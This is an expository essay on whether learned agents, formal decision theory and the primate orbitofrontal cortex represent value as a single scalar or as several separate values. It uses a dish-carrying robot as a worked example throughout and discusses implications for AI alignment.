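# Single and Plural Value Representations in Learned Agents, and What They Mean for Alignment

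## What it means for an agent to hold one value or several

In economics, neuroscience and artificial intelligence (AI), an agent is anything that selects actions, such as a shopper, a monkey in a laboratory, a program that plays a video game or a language model. An agent usually has several things at stake but does only one thing at a time. In an old account from economics, the agent combines everything at stake into a single number for each option and picks the option with the highest number. In rival accounts, it keeps its considerations separate until late in the decision or never combines them. The difference matters for AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that pursue what people intend, because a system that combines safety and usefulness into one score may fail in different ways from one that tracks them separately.

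A household robot that carries dishes from the kitchen to a cupboard can illustrate these terms. Its owner cares about its speed, its safety (there is a dog and a vase on the floor), and how tidy it leaves the rooms.

### Reward, value and policy

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from numerical feedback called reward. Suppose a robot carries dishes to a cupboard, and its engineers subtract 1 for each step on the way and give 10 for the step that brings the dishes to the cupboard. From the kitchen door the trip takes three steps, so the rewards are −1, −1, 10. The robot's *policy*, written π, is its rule for acting. For every state s (where the robot stands, what lies on the floor), the policy gives each possible action a probability.

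Reward measures only the present moment. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) contrasts it with the *value function*, which measures performance in the long run. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines the value of a state s under a policy π as

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here E stands for the average over everything that might happen when the agent starts in s and follows π, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, the state at the kitchen door is worth −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2, even though the next reward is −1. If the robot drops the dishes at the last step on one trip in five, and gets 0 instead of 10, the value falls to 4.58. Q(s, a) is the same average for an agent that takes action a first and then follows π. Any number that represents how good a state or option is overall is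 a *scalar value*.

The engineers could instead give separate feedback for speed, safety and tidiness. Each reward is then a list of three numbers, and so is the value of each state or plan. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, define this *value vector* with the formula above, applied to each aim separately. Say the robot has three plans:

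| Plan | Speed | Safety | Tidiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short way, past the vase | 8 | −4 | 5 |
| Long way, round the table | 5 | −1 | 5 |
| Long way, picking up toys | 2 | −1 | 9 |

No plan is best on every aim, so the vectors alone do not determine which plan the robot should choose. A *scalarization* is a rule that turns a vector into one number, for example a weighted sum. With weights of 0.5 for speed, 0.3 for safety and 0.2 for tidiness, the plans score 3.8, 3.2 and 2.5, and the robot goes past the vase. Changing the weights to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 gives the plans scores of 1.4, 2.0 and 1.9, and the robot goes round the table.

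A single value also makes it harder to see why an agent acted as it did. Hayes and colleagues imagine engineers asking why a robot smashed a vase. From a scalar value, the engineers learn only that swerving would have scored 3.451 units lower. From separate values, they learn that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the family dog by 0.5%. They can then ask whether the robot misjudged the risk to the dog or gave that risk the wrong weight, since the two errors need different fixes.

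### Three places where aims can merge

Several aims can become one number in the training signal, the value estimate or the decision variable. The *training signal* is the feedback that changes the agent as it learns. It can be the reward itself or the prediction error, which is the gap between the outcome the agent expected and the one it got. The *value estimate* is what the agent has learned to expect from a state or action. The *decision variable* is the internal quantity the agent uses to compare options when it chooses.

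Neuroscientists make similar distinctions. *Role of the primate ventral striatum as a neural hub* separates the brain's estimate of expected reward from the prediction error that updates it, and *Economic and social values in the brain* sorts value signals by whether they arise when an animal or person receives a reward, learns from it or chooses. Under the common currency hypothesis, the brain puts different kinds of goods on one shared scale in order to choose among them. This is a claim about the decision variable, so a value signal somewhere in the brain is weak evidence for it. Stott and Redish (2015) pointed out in *Representations of Value in the Brain* that many regions carry such signals and that it was unclear whether the signals have to agree.

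*Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment that isolates the effect of the training signal. A program moved about a ten-by-ten grid and ate five fruits, worth 1 point each, scattered over ten possible locations. Its neural network had ten groups of outputs, or heads. Each head rated the four possible moves, and a final layer added the ten ratings together. One version trained the sum against the total reward, and the other trained each head on the reward from one location. Both versions chose moves by the summed rating, so both had a scalar decision variable, but the version with ten training signals learned markedly better. Both networks had the wiring for ten values, but only the second was trained to represent the value of fruit at a particular location in each head, so a network's architecture does not show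 how many values it holds.

With a weighted sum, combining the rewards at each step gives the same exact values as combining the component values afterwards. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, prove that if the total reward is a weighted sum of components, then the total value of a policy is the same weighted sum of the component values. Other rules lack this property. Suppose a rule scores a plan by its lowest-scoring aim, and a plan earns 2 for speed and 0 for safety on the first step, then 0 for speed and 2 for safety on the second. Applying the rule at each step and adding the results gives 0 + 0 = 0, while applying it to the undiscounted totals gives 2. For this reason Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, insist that a non-linear rule must apply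 to accumulated returns, not to the reward at each step.

Keeping the estimates separate also lets engineers check which ones affect the agent's choices. MacGlashan and colleagues measure the "influence" of a component by how far the chosen action shifts when they leave that component out. In the robot's table, tidiness adds 5 to both the short way and the plain long way, so despite its size it doesn't affect the choice between those two.

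The robot can also learn from one total reward but choose between plans using several values. It might learn to predict arrival times and collisions separately, then discard every plan with a collision risk above 1% and take the fastest of the rest, without computing an overall score.

### What choices leave open

The robot always ends by sending one command to its wheels, but this doesn't imply that it gave each plan a score. *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice* (Piantadosi and Hayden, 2015) shows this for pairs of gambles. An agent that multiplies each prize by its probability and takes the gamble with the larger product computes a scalar for each option. The paper's alternative rule chooses without scoring either gamble. It measures how much the gambles differ in probability and in prize, each relative to the average, and picks the gamble that is better on the attribute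 with the larger relative difference.

A robot must choose which of two rooms to tidy. In the bedroom it has a 0.8 chance of clearing 5 toys before its owner returns, and in the living room a 0.5 chance of clearing 10. If it multiplies probability by number of toys, it gets 4 for the bedroom and 5 for the living room, so it chooses the living room. If it instead compares probabilities and toys separately and follows the larger relative difference (the difference divided by the mean), it gets 0.3/0.65 = 0.46 for probability and 5/7.5 = 0.67 for toys, so it chooses the living room again. The two rules always agree. If the probabilities are P + p and P − p, and the numbers of toys are R + r and R − r, the first room has the larger product when (P + p)(R + r) > (P − p)(R − r). This simplifies to p/P > −r/R, which is a comparison of relative differences, so we can't tell the two rules apart from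 choices of this kind, however many we observe.

Piantadosi and Hayden extend the result to options with many attributes, as long as the utility is a sum of one term per attribute or an increasing function of such a sum. The agent adds up the differences between the options on each attribute and checks whether the total is above zero. Comparing the short way with the plain long way under the first set of weights gives 1.5 − 0.9 + 0 = 0.6. The agent doesn't compute a scalar for each plan, but it still uses a scalar decision variable, 0.6, in which speed offsets safety. The proof also covers only choices between two options.

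Padoa-Schioppa (2015), in a commentary also titled *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice*, objected that the rule needs attributes with magnitudes, such as probability, whereas apple flavour is not larger or smaller than orange flavour. Piantadosi and Hayden (2015), in *Response*, answered that an agent could look up a number for each flavour in an internal table and proceed as before. The rule then works mathematically, although a table that ranks flavours by appeal looks much like a small value scale.

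A *fitted utility* is a number that a researcher assigns to an outcome so that the numbers predict an agent's choices. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, explain that many economists use it only to describe people as choosing *as if* they maximized it. If the robot follows a lexicographic rule, taking the safest plan and using speed only to break ties, it goes the plain long way. A researcher who fits weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 will predict every choice among the three plans correctly, though the robot contains no weights. If someone then clears a corridor, the robot has a fourth plan with speed 20, safety −1.1 and tidiness 5. This plan's fitted utility is 6.45, far above the rest, but the robot refuses it because the long way has a higher safety score of −1. The researcher can refit with a much heavier weight on safety and predict correctly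 again, but the new weights will also fail if another plan is slightly less safe and fast enough to outscore the long way.

### Looking inside a network

Recordings can get past this impasse, but they can also mislead. Piantadosi and Hayden simulated a signal that carried only the difference between the options on the deciding attribute. It correlated at 0.83 with the difference in expected value, so an experimenter could easily mistake it for a utility signal.

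Researchers can inspect artificial neural networks more closely than brains. A network processes its input in layers, and its state at each layer is a list of numbers, the *activations*. The list can be pictured as a point in a space with very many dimensions. Some concepts correspond to *directions* in that space, and the further the point lies along a concept's direction, the more strongly that concept is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the methods for finding and testing such directions.

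A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to read a quantity from a network's activations. A linear probe computes w·h + b, where h is the list of activations and w and b are learned. For the robot, researchers would record activations as it nears the vase, label each recording with the true collision risk, train the probe on these recordings, and test whether it predicts the risk in new cases. They should also train the same probe on random labels. If it does almost as well on those, its success comes from its own flexibility, not from what the network contains.

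Even when a probe succeeds, it shows only that the information is present in the activations. Suppose engineers trained the robot for speed and safety alone. It has to detect objects on the floor to steer around them, so a probe could probably read tidiness from its activations, even though tidiness plays no part in what it does. Barez and colleagues add that a probe may detect something correlated with the quantity rather than the quantity itself, and that later layers may never use what the probe reads.

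To test whether an agent uses a direction in its activations, researchers have to intervene on it. *Steering* adds a multiple of the direction to the activations, and *ablation* removes their component along it. If the activations are (3, 4) and the direction is (1, 0), steering with a strength of 2 gives (5, 4) and ablation gives (0, 4). If the robot avoids the vase when researchers add the "collision risk" direction, and passes close to the vase when they remove that direction, then the direction influences the choice. Neither method is conclusive, because behaviour that survives ablation may rely on a second copy of the information elsewhere in the network, and a steering vector may disturb several features at once.

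Showing that the robot has one value scale would take more evidence than this. The same direction would have to track improvements in speed, safety and tidiness, and raising a plan's score along it would have to make the robot favour that plan, whichever aim the plan served. If the direction met these conditions only for speed, it would be one entry in a value vector.

### Misgeneralization and extreme tradeoffs

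In alignment, *misgeneralization* means competent behaviour in new situations that serves a different aim from the one training was supposed to instil. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for it. In the new situation, the model must have the capabilities that the intended goal requires, and its behaviour must fit some other goal but not the intended one. A model counts as capable if a little extra tuning would let it do the task well. The test does not require the model to represent a goal internally.

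One of their agents earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers swapped in a partner that took a wrong order, the agent followed that one too, still steering skilfully round obstacles while its score fell. When they turned its view upside down instead, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability. Another of their agents had competing aims, collecting apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. It was trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, and in 200-step tests it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not do this.

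The robot might train only in homes where the fastest route is also safe, then speed past a toddler in a new home. This would be misgeneralization if a few corrections could teach it to slow down. Driving into walls would merely be incompetence. The two failures need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that better planning can make things worse when the planner has the wrong goal.

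In an *extreme tradeoff*, an agent gives up a large amount of one valued thing for a small gain in another. "Large" and "small" need a scale that doesn't depend on units, since measuring safety in millimetres of clearance instead of metres would change every number. One workable scale is the range between the worst and best available plans on each aim. A test could then count a choice as extreme if the agent gives up more than half the range on one aim to gain less than a twentieth of the range on another, when a plan without that sacrifice was available. These cut-offs are arbitrary, so a researcher has to fix them before looking at the results. An extreme choice may still be correct if the agent's owner would accept the exchange, so a test for alignment has to compare the agent's rate of exchange with the owner's.

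Under a weighted sum, the weights determine that rate. With 0.5 on speed and 0.3 on safety, one unit of speed is worth about 1.7 units of safety, however little safety is left. But the definition does not require a scalar. The lexicographic robot that refused the cleared corridor never put speed and safety on one scale, yet it made an extreme tradeoff. It gave up 15 points of speed out of a range of 18 (83%) to gain 0.1 points of safety out of a range of 3 (about 3%).

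## When a single number can stand for several aims

The robot that puts safety first and uses speed only to break ties has no overall score, but other agents with several aims choose exactly as if they had one. Decision theory separates the two cases by conditions on what an agent prefers, which apply however the agent computes its choices.

### Choices between gambles

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out the conditions for choices between *lotteries*. A lottery gives each possible outcome a probability, so a plan that delivers the dishes nine times in ten and otherwise breaks the vase is a lottery. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, restate the four axioms, which in words are roughly these:

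- *Completeness.* Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity.* An agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- *Independence.* If the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin flip between A and C to a coin flip between B and C, whatever C is and whatever the coin's bias.
- *Continuity.* If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.

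An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if some function u assigns a number to each outcome so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher average u. The agent's preferences determine u except for its zero and unit, which are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. The same function also gives the agent's preferences between lotteries it has never faced. Some researchers have checked language models' choices against the axioms.

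The theorem doesn't require u to be a weighted sum of the aims. An owner could consider ten broken plates far more than ten times as bad as one and still satisfy all four axioms.

The safety-first robot fails continuity. Suppose plan A has speed 8 and safety −1, plan B has speed 5 and safety −1, and plan C has safety −4. The robot prefers A to B and B to C. It also prefers B to any gamble between A and C with even a tiny chance of C, because that gamble's average safety is below −1. Without that chance, the gamble is just A, which the robot prefers to B. So no gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

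A limit on average risk conflicts with independence. Suppose the owner wants the fastest plan with at most a 10% chance of a breakage. Full speed scores 8 with a 20% risk, half speed scores 5 with no risk, and creeping scores 2 with no risk. The owner prefers half speed because full speed exceeds the limit. Now suppose the owner must choose between two fair coin flips. The first gives either full speed or creeping, with a 10% risk and an average score of 5. The second gives either half speed or creeping, with no risk and an average score of 3.5. The owner prefers the first, so the preference has reversed. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar reversal for constrained reinforcement learning, in which an agent maximizes one reward while keeping the average of another above a threshold. A fixed penalty for each breakage would remove the reversal, but the owner could then prefer a plan that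 exceeds the limit if it were fast enough.

### Rewards over time

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximizing the expected sum of a scalar reward. Bowling and colleagues work out which preferences make this true. They treat a goal as a preference between lotteries over histories, where a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. If these preferences satisfy the four axioms, every history has a utility. Engineers could then set the reward at each step to the change in the history's utility, so that the rewards add up to the utility of the whole history.

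The trouble is that this reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. Standard reinforcement learning uses a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the latest step. To guarantee one, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom. Take two histories A and B, and put the same step t in front of both. The strength of the agent's preference between them must then shrink by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, that depends only on t:

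u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

The five axioms hold if and only if there are a Markov reward r and a discount γ such that u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h) for every step t and history h. A public version of the proof is written in the proof checker Lean. The result assumes finitely many possible observations and actions. Under its definition, one policy is better than another if the agent prefers the histories the first policy produces at every sufficiently long horizon.

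The fifth axiom excludes an owner who scores each trip by the lower of its two totals, speed and safety. A one-step trip that earns 2 for speed and 0 for safety scores 0, and so does a trip that earns 0 for speed and 2 for safety. If a step that earns 2 for speed and 0 for safety is added to the start of each trip, the totals become (4, 0) and (2, 2), which score 0 and 2. The difference in score has gone from 0 to 2, and multiplying 0 by a factor γ can't give 2. If the owner averages these scores over lotteries, the first four axioms hold, so a utility exists, but no Markov reward matches it.

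Memory solves this problem, because if the robot's state includes its running totals, the reward can be the rise in the lower total, which depends only on the latest state and action. Bowling and colleagues suggest the same remedy for an agent that dislikes variation in its returns. Memory wouldn't help with the 10% limit, because preferences that violate independence have no utility over histories.

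### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks have no suitable Markov reward. They defined a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). They assumed finitely many states and actions, deterministic policies, and a discount factor set by the environment.

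In one of their examples, an agent must use a different action in each of two states. Suppose a robot alternates between the kitchen and the hall, and its owner wants it to sweep one and mop the other but doesn't mind which. Call the kitchen rewards for sweeping and mopping k₁ and k₂, and the hall rewards h₁ and h₂. The acceptable policies earn k₁ + h₂ and k₂ + h₁ per round, and the unacceptable ones earn k₁ + h₁ and k₂ + h₂. Each pair adds up to the same total, so the acceptable policies can't both beat the unacceptable ones. Discounting doesn't change this, because it only multiplies the hall rewards by a constant. The problem arises even though the owner has a single aim, because the right action in one room depends on the action in the other. A robot that remembered what it did in the kitchen would not have the problem.

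Such tasks turn up even in random samples. In small environments, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tried, and in nearly every setting some sets had no suitable reward.

The limit is tighter for several aims. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider an agent with several reward functions and a rule that ranks its policies by their average return on each. They prove that if any Markov reward reproduces this ranking, a weighted sum of the original rewards does too. The new reward must use the same states, actions, dynamics and discount factor, and it must reproduce the whole ranking. If engineers only need one chosen deterministic policy to be optimal, a suitable reward always exists. Skalse and Abate require the full ranking because learning in complex environments rarely finds the best policy, so the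 reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly.

A single decision shows why other rules cannot be reduced to one number. Suppose one corridor earns the robot 4 for speed and 0 for safety, and another earns 0 for speed and 4 for safety. A policy that flips a coin between them averages 2 on each. An owner who ranks policies by the lower of their two averages prefers the coin flip to either corridor. But under any scalar reward, the value of the coin flip is the average of the two corridors' values, so it cannot exceed both. Skalse and Abate prove that, apart from degenerate cases, no scalar reward can represent lexicographic rules, rules that count how many thresholds a policy meets, or rules that maximize one return once another has reached a threshold.

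Skalse and Abate's result resembles a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955, but with aims in place of the members of a group. Harsanyi showed that if a group and all its members have von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, and the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member gets the same expected utility from both, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

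This theorem doesn't cover the owner who considers breaking ten plates far more than ten times as bad as breaking one, because that owner cares about the spread of breakages as well as their average. A second theorem covers such attitudes to risk. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank every conceivable trajectory alike, then their returns differ only in their zero point and unit of measurement. Suppose an agent can choose between a certain return of 5 and a 50% chance of 11. It takes the gamble because the average return is 5.5. To make the agent cautious, engineers might want a new reward whose return is the logarithm of the old return, but no Markov reward achieves this across all conceivable trajectories. One may exist for a particular environment, but finding it requires detailed knowledge of that environment.

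Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that suits all of them. Skalse and Abate find a similar limit for instructions about what an agent *could* do, such as always being able to return to its starting point. Engineers who know a house can penalize the robot for entering any spot it can't get back from, but they would need a different list of spots for another house.

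Agents can still learn such tasks, and Skalse and Abate point to existing algorithms for lexicographic and constrained objectives, among others. They leave open how much an agent might lose if engineers approximate such a task with a scalar reward, which matters more in practice than whether the match is exact.

### When neither option is better

Completeness is the axiom that bears most directly on whether values share a scale. It requires that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates how this can fail with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone might prefer neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg should make them prefer it, just as adding a dollar to one of two pots of ten dollars would. But they may well still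 prefer neither, even though they prefer the egg with the dollar to the egg alone. In that case, the egg and the album are not equally good to them. The essay calls this relation a *preferential gap*. Many philosophers explain such gaps by *incommensurability*, the lack of a common unit for measuring both goods.

This small-improvement argument assumes that anything better than the egg is also better than whatever is exactly as good as the egg. A rival explanation is that the person's preferences are indeterminate rather than incomplete, meaning that it is unsettled which ranking the person has. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016) draws this distinction when considering a choice between careers as a clarinettist and as a lawyer.

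Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, show what the other axioms still guarantee. In place of one utility function there is a set of them, U, and the agent likes lottery p at least as much as lottery q exactly when

average of u under p ≥ average of u under q, for every u in U.

The theorem assumes transitivity, independence and a slightly stronger form of continuity. It also requires the possible outcomes to form a compact metric space, as any finite list does. An earlier version, *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2002), quotes von Neumann and Morgenstern's remark that without completeness, utility becomes "a many-dimensional vector concept", an idea they chose not to develop.

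Suppose the robot's owner can't decide between two sets of weights for speed, safety and tidiness, and keeps both. The last column shows the average of the scores under the two sets.

| Plan | Weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Weights 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short way, past the vase | 3.8 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Short way, slightly faster | 4.05 | 1.55 | 2.8 |
| Long way, round the table | 3.2 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
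| Long way, picking up toys | 2.5 | 1.9 | 2.2 |

The plain long way beats the long way with toys under both sets of weights, so the owner prefers it. The short way beats the plain long way under one set and loses to it under the other, which leaves a gap in the owner's preferences between the two. Raising the short way's speed from 8 to 8.5 improves its score under both sets, but the gap remains until the speed reaches 10.

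The average column is a single number that respects every preference the owner has, so a robot that maximizes it will never choose a plan when the owner prefers another that is available. But the average turns the gap into a tie at 2.6 and ranks the slightly faster short way above the long way, though the owner never compared the two. *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* makes the general point that such a function always exists under the theorem's conditions, but that the original preferences can't be recovered from it. This loss matters for an agent that ought to ask its owner before settling a hard tradeoff.

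### Money pumps

A *money pump* is a series of choices that leads an agent to pay for something it could have had for free. If gaps in an agent's preferences always exposed it to money pumps, we might expect capable agents to close those gaps.

In the simplest version, the robot at the kitchen door can take the short way (A) or roll on to a junction, where it can take the long way (B) or turn back to the short way after losing a few seconds (A−). It has a gap between A and B and another between A− and B. Since it doesn't prefer A to B, it may roll on, and since it doesn't prefer B to A−, it may then turn back. If it does both, it ends up with A−, although it could have had A.

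The robot's preferences permit this loss but do not require it. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) therefore builds a version that forces the loss on an agent that plans ahead. A−− is the short way with a longer delay, and B− is the long way with a small delay. The robot has a gap between every version of A and every version of B.

| Step | The robot can take | Or |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A− | go on to step 2 |
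| 2 | A−− | go on to step 3 |
| 3 | B | go on to step 4 |
| 4 | A | take B− |

The robot reasons backwards from step 4, where it might take either A or B−. At step 3 it would take B, because going on might leave it with B−, which is worse than B, and could not get it anything it prefers. At step 2 it might take A−− or go on and get B. At step 1 it takes A−, because going on might leave it with A−−, which is worse than A−, and could not get it anything it prefers. It does this even though it could have had A by declining every offer.

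*There are no coherence theorems* replies with the rule that an agent should never take an option strictly worse than one it has already turned down. A robot with this rule would not take B− at step 4 after declining B, or A−− at step 2 after declining A−. Continuing past step 1 now leads only to A or B, neither of which is worse than A−, so the trap no longer works.

The rule never makes the agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows all the coming choices and it can reason backwards. Suppose it turns down A and then faces B and C. Because it planned ahead, it would have turned down A only if at least one of B and C was not worse than A. If the rule forbids B because B is worse than A, then C is not worse than A. C can't be worse than B either, because transitivity would then make C worse than A.

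Gustafsson's argument assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options the agent can still reach, not on those it turned down earlier. The rule violates this principle. The principle is a reasonable view of rationality, but it isn't a theorem, and engineers can build an agent that remembers what it declined. The essay adds that Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms assume completeness, so they don't work against an agent with incomplete preferences. The threat of exploitation therefore gives little reason to expect every advanced agent to have a single utility function. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* develops the idea into a formal choice rule, designed to produce an agent that pursues goals capably, without accepting sure losses or passing up sure gains, and remains willing to shut down.

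### The dispute over scalar reward

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that intelligence and its abilities can be understood as serving the maximization of reward. A squirrel that minimizes hunger has to find nuts, remember where it buried them and deceive thieves. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, developed new openings in Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Unlike Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that reward can express every goal, this hypothesis concerns the abilities that arise from pursuing a reward. The paper does not prove it, or the further conjecture that a good enough learner in a rich environment would become generally intelligent. It also states that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and attitudes to risk.

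Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, objected to the assumption that reward is a scalar. Two of their points are mathematical. A weighted sum can miss some of the best compromises between aims, and no scalar can represent a lexicographic ranking when the aims vary continuously. For a short fixed list of options, a scalar can represent such a ranking by putting enough weight on the higher-priority aim. Both points limit the goals that a scalar reward can express, but neither refutes Silver and colleagues' hypothesis, which is about abilities. An agent could acquire every ability on their list while pursuing a goal that a scalar can express. The theorems about Markov rewards don't refute the hypothesis either. Silver and colleagues define the environment as responding to the agent's whole history, so the reward can depend on that history too, and such a reward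 can express aversion to risk.

The rest of the case consists of arguments that vary in strength. Vamplew and colleagues contend that pain and hunger cannot be combined into one reward because pain demands an immediate response and hunger can wait. That doesn't follow, since a single reward function can weigh pain and hunger differently depending on the animal's state. Their argument about flexibility is better. Suppose a robot's owner changes how much weight to give speed, safety and tidiness. A robot that has learned a separate score for each can immediately recalculate the total for each of its plans, but a robot that has learned only the totals cannot. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't solve this problem, because it applies to fixed preferences.

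Silver and colleagues illustrate the power of simple rewards with an agent that earns +1 for each round pebble and might learn to use tools, persuade people and found a corporation. Vamplew and colleagues raise a safety concern about this example, comparing it to the thought experiment in which a superintelligent paperclip maker consumes all available resources. The danger arises because the reward counts only pebbles, and a vector reward with no entry for human welfare would have the same problem. However, separate entries would make it easier for people to notice what is missing.

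Vamplew and colleagues concede that an agent trained on a single scalar reward might develop several rewards of its own. Evolution selects for reproduction alone, yet it produced animals with separate drives for food, water and company. But they argue that designing several rewards is more practical than waiting for an agent to develop them.

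## Whether the cortex compares options on one scale

A monkey that is both thirsty and lonely must choose which need to meet first. Neuroeconomists usually explain such choices with the common currency hypothesis, which holds that the brain values different kinds of options on one scale and compares them. The evidence comes mainly from the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), just above the eyes, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, nearer the midline. Activity in both regions tends to vary with how much an animal or person wants what is on offer. It is harder to show that animals choose by comparing these signals, and some neuroscientists doubt that they usually do.

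### An exchange rate for juice

In 2006 the neuroscientists Padoa-Schioppa and Assad published recordings from single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) of monkeys choosing between different amounts of two juices. Monkeys generally prefer grape juice to apple juice, but they choose apple if offered enough of it. Harvard's *transitivity the orbitofrontal cortex and neuroeconomics* (2007) gives the example of a monkey that chooses one unit of grape over three of apple half the time, which means that one unit of grape is worth three of apple to that monkey.

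Monkeys are inconsistent when two offers are close in value, so researchers estimate the exchange rate by fitting a curve to hundreds of choices. Later experiments from Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory used this one:

probability of choosing apple = Φ(a₀ + a₁ ln(apple/grape))

Here apple/grape is the ratio of the amounts on offer, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. Suppose the best fit is a₀ = −2.2 and a₁ = 2. The monkey then takes the apple juice 21% of the time at a ratio of 2, 50% at 3 and 72% at 4. The exchange rate is the ratio at which the bracket equals zero, which is exp(−a₀/a₁) = exp(1.1), or about 3. a₁ measures how consistent the monkey's choices are. With a₀ = −1.1 and a₁ = 1, the exchange rate is still about 3, but the monkey takes the apple juice 34% of the time at a ratio of 2 and 61% at 4.

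So far the exchange rate is only a fitted utility, and a monkey that never scored the juices might produce the same curve. The recordings add evidence about the process. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, describe three kinds of cells. *Offer value* cells track the value of one of the two juices on offer. *Chosen value* cells track the value of whichever juice the monkey takes, and *chosen juice* cells signal only which juice that is. At three apple to one grape, with value measured in units of apple juice, the cells would track these quantities:

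| Offer | Monkey takes | Offer value of grape | Offer value of apple | Chosen value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 grape or 2 apple | grape | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 grape or 6 apple | apple | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 grape or 3 apple | grape | 6 | 3 | 6 |

In the last two rows the monkey gets different juices in different amounts, but a chosen value cell should respond equally to both, while a cell that tracked taste or volume would respond differently. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found that the three variables explained the recordings better than alternatives such as total value, and that the responses didn't depend on which side of the screen a juice appeared on.

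Value signals in the monkey OFC also combine other features of an offer. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai cite experiments in which these signals reflected trade-offs between the amount of juice and the delay or effort needed to get it. In another experiment, male monkeys gave up juice to look at pictures of females, and OFC activity followed the rate at which they did so. In rats, by contrast, separate groups of cells tracked the amount of food and the delay.

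The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls distinguishes a common scale from a common currency. On a common scale, each reward keeps its own neurons, but their signals cover a similar range, so the brain can compare them. With a common currency, the brain converts all rewards into one signal that no longer shows which reward it stands for. An animal that knew only that an option was worth 6 wouldn't know whether to expect grape juice or apple juice. Offer value cells are specific to one juice, so they fit a common scale. Chosen value cells look more like a common currency, but they reflect what the monkey picked, so they are more likely a product of the comparison than an input to it.

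### Disturbing the region

In *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices*, Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020) tested whether OFC activity affects decisions by passing electric current through the region in monkeys. Cells for the two juices are intermixed, so an electrode can't stimulate only the grape cells. The researchers worked around this by using *range adaptation*, in which an offer value cell spreads its firing over the range of values currently on offer.

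Suppose the grape offers are worth between 0 and 9 and the apple offers between 0 and 3, and both kinds of cell fire between 0 and 30 times a second. One extra spike per second then represents 0.3 units of value in a grape cell but 0.1 in an apple cell. If the current adds three spikes per second to each, grape gains 0.9 and apple only 0.3, so the monkey should lean towards grape. If apple had the wider range, the monkey should lean towards apple. In 97 sessions with two monkeys, a current of 50 microamps biased choices towards the juice with the wider range, and in each animal the bias grew with the difference between the ranges. The monkeys also responded faster, as they normally do when the chosen juice is worth more.

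In a separate experiment, the two offers appeared one after the other, and the researchers applied a current of at least 100 microamps, enough to disrupt the cells. The current biased monkeys against whichever offer was showing at the time. It also made their choices less consistent, but only when it came during the second offer, when the monkeys could compare the two.

A current that strong may spread to nerve fibres serving other regions. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, therefore repeated the experiment with 5 to 15 microamps. In 42 sessions with current during the second offer, choices became less consistent but the exchange rate stayed the same, like the drop in a₁ from 2 to 1 in the example above. In 49 sessions with current during the first offer, consistency did not change. The monkeys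 didn't make more errors, respond more slowly or rely more on habits such as repeating their last choice.

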